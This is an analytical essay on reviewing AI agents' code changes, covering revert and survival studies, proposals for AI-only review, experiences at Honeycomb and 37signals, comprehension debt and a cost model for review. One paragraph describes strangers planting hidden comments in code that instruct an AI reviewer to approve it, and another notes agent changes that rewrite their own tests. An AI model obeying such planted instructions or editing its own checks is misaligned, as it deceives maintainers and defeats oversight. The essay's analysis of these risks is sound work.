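Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and they differed in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote a change matters more than whether an agent wrote it. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a pattern associated with security flaws, such as a password written into the code (2.9% against 4.6%). Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times the size of the others, so there was more code in which such patterns could appear.

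The revert figures are less precise than they look. Kraishan searched for commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file and had messages that looked like reverts. As described, this method could count reversals of other changes to the same file, which might explain the high human rate of 11.5%. It also misses faults that developers repaired without using the word "revert".

The human and agent figures also come from different sets of projects. All the human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents had contributed to, but the agents' figures include thousands of changes from other projects. If many of Codex's changes came from small projects with one developer and little later activity, its revert rate would be low for reasons unrelated to its code.

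Among pull requests with review records, Copilot's had the most human reviews, 3.6 each on average. Yet projects reverted Copilot's pull requests about twice as often as Codex's, few of which had any review record. This doesn't mean that review is useless, because developers may give the two agents different tasks, and reviewers spend more time on changes that worry them. To learn what review contributed, Kraishan would have needed to compare reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar difficulty by the same agent.

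Rahman, Begoug and Shihab studied whether teams that accept agents' code soon have to rewrite it. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests for at least five months. Code from the agents that developers direct and supervise to varying degrees, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human-written code. Developers modified Devin's code sooner than human-written code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 of the 22 after allowing for lines in one project tending to change together. This adjustment matters because a single reformatting commit can alter hundreds of lines, which should not count as hundreds of separate failures.

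When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reran the designs of five earlier studies on their own data, changing one measurement choice was enough to change each result. The finding that people do most of the later work held throughout, however, and people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. About a quarter of modifications fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the original. So when a team merges an agent's change without reading it, someone will often have to read it later, and may have to work out what the change was for.

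### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Monperrus would see many of the uninspected merges as teams dropping a step that no longer worked. *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) argues that requiring people to review all the code agents write is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with an error that shows up only when someone runs the code or traces data through it. A person looking at the diff approves it because it reads well and the tests pass. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, so the queue grows and reviewers hurry, which makes their approvals even less reliable.

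Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review each change and call in a person when it is unsure or when the change crosses a set risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person has to be legally accountable. These exceptions make the proposal less radical than its title. An edit to a release pipeline, for example, could easily count as high-risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to set the threshold and who decides whether a change has crossed it. If an agent decides, it could misunderstand a change and neither object to it nor call in a person.

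The paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real issues that users reported in open-source projects. The best systems went from solving under 2% of the issues to over 70% by late 2025. This is good evidence that agents understand unfamiliar code, but weaker evidence about review, because a reviewer has to find a problem that nobody has reported yet.

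One objection Monperrus addresses is that agents will miss damage to a system's overall design. Monperrus replies that teams should protect the design through design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller things anyway. This is fair for organisations that do those things, but a small public project may have no design document, and a maintainer's comment on a pull request may then be its only architecture review.

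Having people review only the hardest changes also creates a problem. Agarwal and colleagues theorize, based on practitioners' accounts, that shallow review erodes the skill needed for good review later. A developer who no longer reads routine changes would review the dangerous ones with less practice and less knowledge of the code. The pair programming and mentoring that Monperrus recommends might also help with this, but only if teams use some of the time they save for them.

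Deliberate manipulation is the most serious objection to relying on AI reviewers alone in public projects, because strangers can submit code with hidden comments that instruct the reviewer to approve it. Monperrus concedes that nobody has fully solved this. Requiring several models to agree makes an attack harder, though one well-written instruction might fool more than one of them. Until there is a better defence, it seems unwise for public projects to accept strangers' code without human review.

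### What merge rates can't tell us about AI-only review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, by Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), has the most direct public figures against AI-only review. The paper, which came two months before Monperrus's, responded to claims by companies that sell AI reviewers. In AIDev, 45.2% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged (127 of 281), compared with 68.4% of those with comments only from people (804 of 1,176). Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace human ones.

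These numbers don't support that conclusion, because a merge rate doesn't measure how good a review was. Suppose 100 pull requests are submitted, 40 of which contain a serious fault. A perfect reviewer would let 60 merge, while one who approved everything without looking would let all 100 merge. A low merge rate can mean that a reviewer discouraged good work or stopped bad work.

It is also unclear whether AI-only review makes changes less likely to merge. None of the AI reviewers in this data approved changes, so a merge generally still needed a person to want it. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they care about. If nobody is interested in a change, an AI reviewer's automatic comments may be the only ones it gets before it is closed. In that case, the lack of human interest explains both the AI-only review and the failure to merge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises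 work by Ehsani and colleagues that fits this explanation. Most of the rejected agent pull requests they examined failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed.

The mix of agents may also differ between the two groups, and Chowdhury and colleagues didn't control for this. Kraishan's table shows how much it could matter. If Codex had written 6% of the first group and 64% of the second, and Copilot had written the rest, the agents' usual merge rates would produce overall rates of about 45% and 68% even if the reviewers made no difference. The real mix is unknown, but a smaller difference in the same direction would still explain part of the gap.

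The comparison also excludes every pull request on which a person formally approved the change or requested corrections, because there was no AI-only group to compare them with. It therefore leaves out the reviews in which people most clearly made a decision. Some of the "AI reviewers" were security scanners, which look for particular flaws and are not designed to judge whether a change should merge.

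Chowdhury and colleagues complain more specifically that AI reviewers produce too much noise. In 60% of the 98 AI-only pull requests that closed without merging, they found that fewer than a third of the comments contained words that suggest a serious or important problem. The complaint is plausible, but they didn't make the same count for the 127 that merged, so we can't tell whether noise contributed to the failures.

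A fairer test would compare the faults that remain after each kind of review. Companies such as Anthropic publish some figures on faults after automated approval, but they choose which changes qualify for it, whereas the public projects in AIDev mostly did not.

### The age of the data

Nearly all of these results describe agents from 2025. Kraishan's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, Soualhi and Suleiman's from June and July 2025, and over 90% of Chung and Hassan's from April to September 2025. The newest are more than a year old, and Anthropic alone released six models between June and September 2026. Today's agents write better code and find more faults in it, so the revert rates and the complaints about noise are probably out of date. The 45.2% figure is very weak evidence of what a current AI reviewer would do.

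People's habits have also changed, as the fall in unreviewed merges by early 2026 shows. The danger of a change that edits its own checks depends less on the generation of model. Better agents may make such changes less often, but a passing test will still be weak evidence if the same change rewrote it.

AIDev now runs to March 2026, but its newer records are increasingly incomplete. GitHub's interface for downloading data doesn't return the list of altered files for exceptionally large pull requests, and Soualhi and Suleiman found this list missing for 65.6% of the pull requests in the latest month. They therefore used only data from the summer of 2025, but even then the missing lists removed nearly 95% of Claude Code's pull requests from their AIDev sample. Researchers who want to know how people review today's agents will have to collect the file lists another way, or they will be studying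 mainly smaller changes.

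## Honeycomb and 37signals: changes that outpace a team's understanding

A team can keep its revert rate low and still lose track of how its software works. This becomes a problem only when someone has to repair the system, extend it or explain to a customer why it did something, which may be months after the merge.

This is the comprehension debt that Agarwal and colleagues warn about. The term is modelled on technical debt, the future work that developers create by taking shortcuts. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) applies it to student teams. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes that usage as the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain and change it. By that definition, one obscure component in a payment system can create a lot of debt, while a throwaway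 script creates none even if nobody can explain it.

Practitioners were using the term "comprehension debt" before most researchers. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) cites a September 2025 post on the Codemanship blog and a later essay by Osmani. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and prefer the name "cognitive debt". Some of those sources use "comprehension debt" only for what one developer doesn't understand and have other names for what the team doesn't understand. The distinction is useful because a gap in one developer's understanding does little harm if a colleague can fill it.

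Teams often take on the debt knowingly. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described running generated code and moving on if it worked, before they could explain it or change it safely.

### Honeycomb's faster merges

Honeycomb sells software for monitoring production systems. In August 2025 its founders asked all employees to aim to double their productivity within a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, published in July 2026, reports that merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. An average day has roughly half as many. Fong-Jones and Murphey (2026) say in a conference talk abstract that the peak has held steady since April.

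Much of the increase came in February 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Between January and March, the number of engineers using Claude Code rose only from 59 to 64, but monthly sessions per user rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb attributes this to engineers no longer supervising each step. By June, AI had contributed to at least 82.6% of new lines of code. A bot that writes changes without anyone guiding it accounted for 8.4% of that month's merges, though a person still requests and reviews its work.

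The codebase doubled from 0.97 million to 1.94 million lines in sixteen and a half months, a net gain of about 59,000 lines a month. The previous doubling had taken nearly three years. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, a senior engineer would have needed under 30 hours a month to read everything new before, which could in principle have fit into spare hours. Now it would take almost 120 hours a month, most of a full-time job.

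### What Honeycomb changed, and what it cost

According to Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices*, the company deploys about once an hour, or 12 to 14 times in a typical workday, with one to three reverts. A bad change reaches every customer at once unless a feature flag limits it, but the next deployment can usually remove it within the hour. Honeycomb also halved its build time by replacing its testing system.

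AI reviewers at Honeycomb comment on changes, but as of July none could approve one. Before allowing that, Honeycomb wants written rules that an agent can check, monitoring that links running code to the pull request it came from, and ways for people to stay aware of changes that no longer need their approval.

One review at Honeycomb shows how an engineer's knowledge of the system can correct an AI reviewer. Liz Fong-Jones, who wrote both of Honeycomb's accounts, submitted an AI-driven optimisation. The AI reviewer reported a severe race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) in one of the caches. Ian Wilkes, another senior engineer, knew that the cache stored only directory names, so the fault couldn't occur. He also thought the optimisation was too complicated and said he would accept the slower original. The company shipped a simpler version with roughly 80% of the gain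 for 10% of the complexity. A reviewer who didn't know the cache might have asked for extra code to prevent a fault that couldn't occur.

Incidents at Honeycomb rose roughly in proportion to pull requests. The company averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, and had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The average for those two quarters is 2.3 times the 2024 level, and Honeycomb says pull requests grew about 2.5 times. None of the incidents was a spectacular failure, such as an agent deleting a database.

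But engineers have to respond to each incident, and the number of incidents rose from about 1.4 a week to about four. Honeycomb acknowledges "real strain on the teams" and a risk of burnout. AI sometimes found the cause of an incident quickly and sometimes led engineers to pursue a wrong answer it had presented confidently.

The additional changes could explain the whole increase in incidents, so the counts can't show whether lost understanding contributed. Repair times would be more informative. One of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources describes a ten-minute fix turning into a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Fong-Jones reports the number of incidents but not how long repairs took.

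Honeycomb's main remedy for lost understanding is a set of AI-built bots that notify people of changes. One shows what is in each hourly release, and another tags the relevant people when infrastructure changes. Fong-Jones reasons that a company that automates the bug-catching part of code review needs another way to spread knowledge. This is sensible, but an engineer who reads a notification learns only that something changed, while a reviewer also had to work out whether the change made sense.

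One unsolved problem is that AI has made patching a symptom so easy that engineers may keep doing it when a redesign would be better, and every patch adds code that someone has to maintain. The company also doesn't yet know whether its preparations are enough for automatic approval, or whether it can keep each failure small as the number of failures grows. In *30 to 70 PRs a day*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Fong-Jones (2026) prefers to track how much code the team has to rework over six months rather than how many pull requests it merges. That measure would catch some problems that reverts miss, such as a working feature that the team has to rebuild before anyone can extend it.

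### Basecamp 5

37signals makes Basecamp, a project management product built on code dating back to 2013. Around February 2026, in the final months before releasing Basecamp 5, the company let its designers build features by prompting agents. Its co-owner and chief technology officer, David Heinemeier Hansson, recalls the reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*: "It's solved. We can just have the designers do the programming."

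Hansson says the result was many pull requests that might each have been justified briefly, but that together "destroyed the architecture of the system". He says programmers had to clean it up by hand.

Hansson explains the cause in 37signals' *AI challenges in software development*, recorded in July. An agent asked for a feature will build it as requested, even if that takes 700 lines where 35 would do. A human programmer would object and offer something like 90% of the feature for 10% of the complexity. Before AI, designers needed a programmer to get a feature working, so they heard the objection early. With agents, they no longer have to wait for a programmer, but they don't hear the objection either.

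The company also merged some of this prompted code directly and cleaned it up later, so review failures explain only part of the damage. 37signals then made a rule that someone more senior should review any change a designer or junior programmer makes to the Ruby or JavaScript code. The senior programmer may discard the implementation and keep only the idea and the visual design. Hansson finds this easier than rejecting a colleague's work, because nobody is attached to code that an agent wrote.

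There are no public figures for how much code the programmers had to repair or how long it took. Hansson also thinks AI made Basecamp 5 much better, and faster to build. But he had good reason to present the experiment as a success, and he knows the code well, so his account of the damage is credible.

### Why review of single changes misses this

Suppose the online shop asks agents to add refunds, discounts and a sales report over a month. Each feature needs to round amounts of money, and each agent writes its own short rounding function. All three functions are correct, and a reviewer who sees only one has little reason to object to ten clear lines. When the tax rules change, someone has to find and update all three. If they miss the one in the sales report, the report no longer matches the invoices.

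This fault arose from how the changes relate to one another, so no single pull request contained it. Doubling the number of changes from twenty to forty roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 190 to 780. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer can't know which ones matter without knowing what else the team has recently merged.

Reviewers also compare a change with the current code, so if earlier changes have already made the design a bit worse, another small compromise looks normal. And a diff shows only what the agent built, so the reviewer has to imagine the 35-line alternative.

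A good reviewer can overcome some of this by searching for existing rounding functions, and an AI reviewer with access to the whole codebase can search every time. It is harder to decide when twenty tolerable compromises have become too many, because no single change is the obvious place to stop.

### Better models or an owner for the design

Hansson expects better models to solve much of the problem. In June he said in On Rails' *DHH* that people could still wreck a careful architecture surprisingly quickly with agents, but that the next model might end this. In August he told Fridman that "things are quite different now".

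Jared Smith, a critic quoted in Pipeline Mag's *37signals' Basecamp 5 Passed Every Pull Request Review, Then Broke* (2026), takes the opposing view. He argues that using a stronger model to write each pull request wouldn't fix the real failure, which was that "nobody owned the aggregate". The article is AI-generated, and its title is overstated, because 37signals merged some of the code directly.

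Better models should help more than Smith allows. A model that reads the whole codebase before it starts can reuse the existing rounding function, or reorganise the code first so that the new feature takes only 20 lines. But it still builds what it is asked to build. Two designers can ask for features that don't belong in the same product, and two agents can build both well. Someone has to be able to refuse one of the requests, and Hansson himself complained that agents don't refuse.

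The number of changes matters too. As with Anthropic's reverts, the total damage can grow even if the average change does less of it.

Hansson's later work fits both views. He says he hand-wrote none of the code in the latest version of Omarchy, his Linux distribution, but reviewed the "shape" of all of it and the individual lines of the most critical parts. Omarchy had both much better models than Basecamp 5 had in February and an expert overseeing the whole design. In the same interview, he said Basecamp and the company's email service had been "surprisingly tricky" to speed up fully with agents, and he agreed that working this way on a large existing codebase still takes a programmer.

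### Experiments on understanding

Several experiments have tested whether developers understand code that AI helped them write. In the best known, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar Python library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that those with an AI assistant scored lower on a comprehension quiz afterwards, especially if they had left it to generate the code.

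Oertel and colleagues also summarise three other small experiments. Qiao and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot improved 15 people's performance on a task in an existing codebase, but not their understanding of the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people with and without AI, but those who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it. When Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot.

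Oertel and colleagues' experiment measured understanding more practically, by asking 35 students, academics and professional developers to find errors in code. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each program the participant had written and five in a ready-made version of the third. Participants did not know about this test beforehand.

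| | Written alone | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per error found, after statistical adjustment | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but the difference was modest and uncertain. After adjustment, they needed 21.7% less time per error in code they had written alone, with a plausible range of about 1% to 38%. AI saved ten minutes of writing but added 30 seconds to each search, so a developer would have to search the code about twenty times to lose the time saved. This calculation excludes the errors people missed, any one of which could take far more than ten minutes to deal with in a live system.

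The comparison with unfamiliar code supports rules, such as Anthropic's, that make authors responsible for their changes. Participants who had used AI kept about five-sixths of the speed advantage that authors working alone had over people new to the code. For programs this small, the person who prompted the code is a much better choice to fix it than a colleague who has never seen it.

These results may differ in a large system. The programs were a single method long, and participants were tested in the same session. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory fades, so the benefit of having written the code may be smaller after six months. On the other hand, participants used a fairly weak model through a chat window and had to fit its code into the program themselves. An agent does that for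 them, and Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that people then learn less.

Participants didn't clearly use the time they saved to check the AI's code more thoroughly, and ten admitted they had checked it only superficially. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had significantly worse understanding. None of these experiments followed a team over months or measured what colleagues lose when they stop reviewing each other's changes, as is the case at Meta and Anthropic.

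### Which remedies have evidence

Tavantzis and colleagues collected many proposed remedies, from smaller pull requests to an agent that quizzes developers and blocks a commit until they can explain the code. They recorded what practitioners recommend but didn't test whether any of it works.

Reviewing the design before an agent writes the code is the most promising approach, because acting on an objection takes the least work at that point. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a team there that tried this from February 2026. Teammates who shared a time zone had been reviewing each other's work quickly, while others got stuck as either reviewers or producers, and everyone was specialising too narrowly. The team began reviewing the plan and prompt for each task before any coding, and everyone took part in reviews for the larger tasks.

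Team members felt more aware of each other's work, and the team didn't seem to slow down. But it later dropped the strict version of plan review because many tasks were too simple to need it. Some of the resulting tests are now hard to maintain without AI, and the code has fragile parts that the author thinks people wouldn't have written. Plan review therefore seems to protect knowledge of what the system is for better than it protects code quality. This is one team's impression, with no comparison group.

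Other organisations are also shifting human review from the details of code to its design. A team at Google Cloud stopped arguing over style in agent-written code and concentrated on architectural blueprints. In its guidance for Kiro, Amazon advises developers to read every line at first, then let an AI reviewer handle the early passes while they judge the design and its effects on other systems.

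A team could test plan review with little effort by randomly assigning medium-sized tasks to either plan review or ordinary review. Three months later, it could ask a teammate who hadn't worked on a task to find errors planted in a copy of the code. This would use Oertel and colleagues' method to measure what teammates had learned, after a realistic delay.

Naming an owner for each part of the system answers Smith's objection directly, but no experiment covered here has tested it. The owner needs the authority to refuse changes and enough time to follow them. At Honeycomb's rate of growth, that takes several owners, and somebody still has to look after how the parts fit together. Some of Tavantzis and colleagues' sources recommend rotating ownership so that knowledge doesn't depend on one person. But rotation leaves each owner less time to build up that knowledge, so a small team might do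 better with one long-term owner and a deputy.

Periodic review of the whole system is also untested. One proposal is a quarterly audit in which the team identifies frequently changed files, checks which came from AI, and finds out whether two engineers can explain each one. The audit measures understanding directly, and it can detect duplicated functions and accumulated compromises that reviewers of single changes miss. But at 59,000 lines a month, Honeycomb would add about 177,000 lines between audits, so it would make more sense to audit after a set amount of new code than every quarter.

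Explanations on demand have come closest to a controlled test. Oertel and colleagues cite a 16-person experiment by Chou and colleagues in which a graphical map of an agent-built project drew developers' attention to how its components relate. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, people who frequently checked the AI's work understood the code better, though more engaged developers may both check more often and understand more. Hansson says that when he questioned GPT-5.5 about code that looked too long, he got a convincing explanation of the timing problems the code prevented.

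Some developers go further and have agents diagnose and repair code that no person understands, relying on tests to catch mistakes. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* puts the effectiveness of this approach at only 53.9%. An agent's explanations are most useful to someone who knows enough to doubt them, as Wilkes did when the AI reviewer reported a fault that the cache couldn't have.

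## Measuring what review costs and what it prevents

A team deciding how much human review to keep needs to know how much time reviews take and what they prevent. The time is easier to measure because every pull request has timestamps. Prevented incidents leave no record, so companies count reverts, failed releases and outages, and try to infer from those what review prevented.

### The common measures

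| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first review | Time from opening a pull request to the first response | An AI reviewer's automatic comment can stop the clock |
| Waiting time | Time when nobody is working on the change | A wait costs little if the author has other work to do |
| Reviewer hours | Time people spend reading and commenting | Few tools record it, and it leaves out the author's time |
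| Approvals per change | Recorded decisions to accept | An approval counts even if the approver read nothing |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that developers later undo | It misses faults that developers repair with another change |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair | It depends on how many changes share a deployment |
| Incidents per change | Incidents divided by merged changes | It can fall while the total rises |
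| Total incidents | All incidents in a period | It also rises when staff report incidents more diligently |
| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failed deployment | A typical value hides the worst cases |

Reviewer hours can badly understate how much time a review takes. Bhati cites research at Google in which an average change took its author about 60 minutes of active work to get through review. A 15-minute review can therefore take more than an hour of people's time. Some of the author's hour is spent fixing real problems, though, which is part of the benefit of review.

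Many organisations take their definitions from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. DORA defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, usually a rollback or a quick fix. In 2024 it added the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and made because of a production incident. DORA treats both as measures of instability. It now counts recovery time as a measure of throughput, along with deployment frequency and the time from commit to production.

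The change fail rate can vary a lot even when the quality of the code stays the same. Suppose one change in a hundred is faulty. A team that deploys each change separately has a change fail rate of 1%. If it deploys the same changes in batches of 20, about 18% of its deployments contain at least one fault. If a company moves to smaller, more frequent releases, as many do when they adopt agents, the rate will fall even if the same share of changes is faulty.

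The rework rate is better at picking up faults that surface late. If a fault appears three months after release, the original deployment counts as a success because nobody had to intervene immediately, but the emergency repair still counts as rework. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends watching this rate for early signs that AI-assisted development is causing problems. It also advises discussing the figures in regular team retrospectives, which it describes as often more effective than detailed tracking tools.

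An average is not enough to describe recovery time. If a company recovers from nine failures in five minutes each and from a tenth in 24 hours, its median recovery time is five minutes and its mean is about two and a half hours. A customer could not tell from either figure that the service had been down for a day.

### Approval by people outside the team

Many companies have sent changes for approval to a change advisory board or to a senior manager outside the team. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that these arrangements harm software delivery performance.

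Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by a company that sells deployment software, quotes the original research, which found that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery and had "no correlation with change fail rate". Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Performance here includes speed, which almost any extra approval would reduce, so the lack of correlation with failures is more informative.

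These are correlations, and companies with dangerous systems are more likely to set up approval boards. If their changes were riskier, boards could prevent some failures and still show no correlation with the failure rate. But the finding is plausible, because someone who doesn't work on a system has little chance of noticing a subtle fault in a change to it.

It isn't evidence against review by a teammate, which is enough for separation of duties as DORA describes it. A senior engineer who works on the same system is also in a much better position to judge a change than a manager who doesn't, so Amazon's disputed sign-off rule could have worked well or badly depending on who signed.

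### Counts and opinions in 2026

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from the two years up to March 2026, covering 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most.

| Measure | Change between lowest and highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time to first review | +156.6% |
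| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros has a commercial interest in these results. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company says it operates the largest "Token Engineering platform", which collects this kind of data. It also recommends that companies measure their engineering work closely and give their agents better guidance, so it benefits if readers conclude they have a problem they can't see.

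The finding that incidents per pull request more than tripled doesn't fit the other figures. If incidents rose by 57.9%, merges per developer rose by 16.2% and the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per merge would have risen by about 36%. For both incident figures to be true of the same teams, their total merges would have had to fall by more than half. The bug figures are more consistent, since a 54% rise per developer implies a rise of about 33% per pull request, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports.

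Faros used any measure for which at least six companies had records, so the data for different measures may come from different companies. Averaging percentage changes across teams could also inflate the result. A team that goes from one incident per thousand merges to ten has a 900% increase, which would pull up the average even if several other teams had no change. Until Faros explains the gap, the smaller increase is safer to plan with.

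Larger pull requests may explain much of the rise in bugs. Dividing the increase in bugs per pull request by the increase in size suggests that bugs per changed line fell by about 15%. Faros acknowledges that it hasn't yet checked how much of the decline in quality comes from larger pull requests.

The review times come from work-tracking tools, where a task can stay "in review" overnight while nobody reads it. These times show that changes wait much longer, but not how many hours people spend reviewing them. The rise in unreviewed merges may also be partly due to a rise in merges overall.

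Faros had no comparison group. Most teams presumably used AI most heavily in the latest quarters, so the figures include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs or stricter incident reporting. Agents acting on their own opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so the results are mainly about people who write code with AI's help and may not apply to automated changes like those Meta's RADAR merges.

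In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani argues that organisations with competing commercial interests keep finding the same decline in quality, which is better evidence than any one vendor's report. But Osmani also writes that Faros found that the defect rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%", which would be a sixfold increase. Faros reported a 54% increase, compared with a 9% increase in its previous study.

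*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The figure comes from a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools, of 300 senior leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. Undo conducted the survey in July and August.

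The 81% is the share of leaders who believed this had happened at least once, so it doesn't measure how often AI causes incidents. If every company had twelve incidents in six months and AI contributed to 13% of them, about 81% of the companies would have had at least one AI-linked incident. If Undo had asked about incidents linked to code that people wrote without AI, the share would probably have been close to 100%.

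The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Managers can't observe either directly, and even developers misjudge their own work. Bhati describes an early 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks. They expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but people are probably still poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

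The surveys and the counts agree on the general direction. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, also cited by Bhati, higher AI adoption was associated with more throughput and less stability. But a rise in incidents doesn't show how many a human reviewer would have prevented.

### When a review is worth doing

The trade-off between the loss a review is likely to prevent and its cost can be written as a rule. A team should review a change if

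p × d × L > c + w

Here p is the chance that the change will do harm after passing every other check, d is the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem, and L is the loss if nobody does. The costs of review are c for the reviewer's time and w for the delay.

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, ten of which would cause an incident without review. A risk score like Meta's flags 10% of the changes, including six of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they read, and each review takes 15 minutes. All of these figures are assumptions.

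| | Flagged changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident | 6 | 4 |
| Incidents that review prevents | 3 | 2 |
| Reviews per incident prevented | 333 | 4,500 |
| Reviewer hours per incident prevented | 83 | 1,125 |

Reviewing every change prevents five incidents, and reviewing only the flagged tenth prevents three of them. Preventing the other two takes another 2,250 hours of review, more than a year of one engineer's work. Many companies could prevent more than two incidents by having that engineer improve their tests and monitoring instead.

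If an engineer's hour costs $100, each review costs $25. Review is then worthwhile for a flagged change if an incident costs more than about $8,300, and for an unflagged change if it costs more than $112,500. A company whose incidents cost $30,000 each should therefore review only the flagged changes. If each review also causes a delay that costs $50, the thresholds triple to $25,000 and $337,500, but the company should still do the same.

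Including the author's time can reverse this result. If each review also takes an hour of the author's time, as at Google, the total cost is $125, not counting delay. The threshold for flagged changes rises to about $41,700, so at $30,000 an incident even those reviews cost more than they save, unless the author's hour also improves the code in other ways.

An AI reviewer reduces p for the people who review changes after it. If it reads all 10,000 changes first and stops half of the harmful ones, three remain among the flagged changes. People who catch half of those prevent 1.5 incidents, or one per 667 reviews. They prevent fewer if they tend to notice the same faults as the AI reviewer. Anthropic quoted $15 to $25 per AI review in March, about the cost of 15 minutes of this engineer's time.

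The rule leaves out other purposes of review, such as sharing knowledge and providing evidence for auditors, which may justify a review regardless of the calculation's result.

### How much reviewers catch

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the harmful changes is the weakest part of the example. The table shows how many hours of review it takes to prevent one incident if reviewers catch more or less than half.

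| Share of harmful changes caught | Flagged changes | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 417 hours | 5,625 hours |
| 50% | 83 hours | 1,125 hours |
| 80% | 52 hours | 703 hours |

If reviewers catch a smaller share of faults (a lower d), every review is less valuable, but the order in which to do them rarely changes, because each flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as each unflagged one. Reviewing unflagged changes first would make sense only if reviewers were more than 13.5 times as good at finding faults in them.

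Experiments suggest a wide range for d. People in Oertel and colleagues' study found about 67% of the errors in a short program they had never seen. That is close to a best case, because the participants knew the program contained errors. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Code reviewers usually spend longer on a decision than people answering prompts, so they probably do better than the testers. But if harmful changes are as rare as in the example, a reviewer finds one only about once in 333 flagged changes, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare.

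The faults behind incidents may also be harder to find than planted ones. Meta's experts apparently thought human reviewers wouldn't have detected any of the incidents the experts examined. If that is typical, d could be well below 50% for a change that has already passed good automated checks.

Review prevents fewer incidents if changes get larger and review time stays the same. At an assumed reading speed of 500 lines an hour, a reviewer can read 125 lines in 15 minutes. If a typical change grows by half, as in Faros' data, to about 190 lines, a reviewer who still spends 15 minutes on it can read only two-thirds. If faults are equally likely anywhere in the change, d falls from 50% to about 33%, and reading the flagged changes prevents two incidents instead of three.

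AI-written code may also take longer to read carefully. Faros argues that its good names and consistent style often make it look like the work of someone who knows the system, while its logical errors are hard to spot. A reviewer has to work out what problem the code is meant to solve and whether it does so. This matches what many engineers describe, but Faros offers it as an interpretation of the longer review times and didn't measure it.

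Requiring review of every change can therefore prevent fewer incidents than requiring it only for flagged changes. Suppose that reading all 10,000 changes tires the reviewers so much that d falls to 25%. They then prevent 2.5 incidents in 2,500 hours. If they read only the flagged changes and caught half of the harmful ones among them, they would prevent three incidents in 250 hours.

A company can measure d by planting known faults in pull requests and blocking those pull requests from merging even if the reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 20 of 40 planted faults, d is probably between about 35% and 65%, which is precise enough for most decisions. The planted faults need to resemble the ones that caused past incidents, because obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are. It is fair to tell reviewers that the company runs these tests, without saying when.

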